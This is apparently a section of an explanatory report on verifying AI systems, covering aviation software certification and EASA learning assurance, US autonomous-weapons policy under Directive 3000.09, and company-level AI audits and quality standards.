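Most of the AI Act doesn't apply to cars and aircraft, which have their own rules, including the recorder rules for cars. Aviation has stricter approval rules than the car industry. An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design, and the regulator judges the software mainly on evidence of how engineers built it.

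The usual standard, DO-178C, sets objectives according to how bad a failure would be. Software whose failure could cause a crash has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them. Engineers must trace each requirement to its code and tests, and be able to trace the code back to a requirement. The regulator's specialists review this material during development.

For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program deploys a brake only if the wheels are on the ground and the engines are idling. Testing this takes three cases: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. If the programmer forgot to check the engines, the second case would expose the mistake.

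None of this works well for a neural network. Its code is mostly multiplications and additions, so one input can run nearly every line. Full code coverage would therefore reveal almost nothing about the network's behaviour, which depends on its weights. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement such as "detect other aircraft".

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is developing a substitute that it calls *learning assurance*. As its 2024 concept paper describes it, the developer

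1. defines the conditions in which the system will operate, such as weather, altitude and lighting;
2. shows that the training and test data represent those conditions;
3. documents the training and tests the model on data kept separate from it;
4. verifies that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the trained one.

The last step matters because engineers often shrink or convert a model to fit the aircraft's hardware. They then have to test the new version separately, as with Sable's integer models.

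In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed requirements for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. It covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, but not systems that act with little or no human supervision. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply these general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Until the rules are final, developers need EASA's agreement on how to show that a particular system is safe.

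Of the regimes considered here, aviation comes closest to requiring verification before trust, because an outside regulator sees detailed evidence and can refuse approval. But this evidence is confidential, so passengers have to trust the regulator. It also covers the design, not particular decisions in flight. For evidence of what happens in flight, airlines must carry crash-protected flight recorders, and independent investigators have a legal right to the data. The recordings show much of what the aircraft did, which complements the certification file's evidence of what the software should have done.

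### Human judgment in autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 sets out American policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

The directive requires realistic testing before such a weapon enters service, including against opponents who adapt to it. If its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again. The weapon must stay within the limits its commander intended, including those on time and area. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get its operator's input before continuing. This resembles runtime assurance, though the directive leaves the design of the check to the engineers.

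Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, once before formal development and again before they enter service. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

The directive lists traceability as one of the department's ethical principles for AI. It means that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. Those staff work for the department that owns the weapon. Secrecy makes that arrangement hard to avoid, but a foreign government or a victim's family could not use this record to verify an attack.

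The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise, in its best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve each target. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon that then selects individual targets itself.

Human Rights Watch and other critics object that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and want the law to require meaningful human control instead. The department says the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. This is reasonable up to a point, because a missile defence system would be useless if a person had to approve every shot. But a standard that varies this much is hard for an outsider to check. An investigator could establish who released the weapon and what that person knew, and still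 have no agreed test of whether the judgment was sufficient.

Two later decisions affect how much the directive achieves. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the office that independently oversees operational testing by about half. The testing requirements stayed the same, but fewer people now check whether the armed services meet them. In January 2026 he ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Suppliers under such contracts can't forbid a use that the law permits, so the department's own policy becomes a more important limit. The department can rewrite that policy without a vote in Congress, but it must tell Congress about changes and report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves.

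### Auditing a company and verifying a decision

Newer American measures apply to the company instead of the product. SB 315 in Illinois provides for annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

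Europe has a similar instrument, EN 18286, which is a standard for the quality management system that the AI Act requires providers to have. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its official recognition to 14 October 2026. Like its counterpart, EN 18286 is about how a company works, for example how it tests systems, handles complaints and corrects faults.

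An auditor of this kind checks whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. That could have been valuable at OpenAI, where one weakness was how staff responded to the June alert, because a proof of inference would not have revealed that weakness.

But an audit supports only weak conclusions about individual decisions. If an auditor checks 60 decisions drawn at random from a million and finds nothing wrong, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad decisions is just under 5%, by the same reasoning as for failure-free test hours. Nearly 49,000 of the million could therefore still be bad. An investigator looking into the call that came in at 02:14 needs the record of that call.

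A company audit may also not cover the system that caused the harm. The developer of a language model could pass its audit every year while a clinic feeds the model the wrong patient's records, or while another company's controller ignores its output. An auditor can help with individual decisions mainly by checking what is needed to verify them later: whether new log entries are stored outside the operator's control as they are added, whether the log totals match an independent count, and whether the model in service is the one the company tested.
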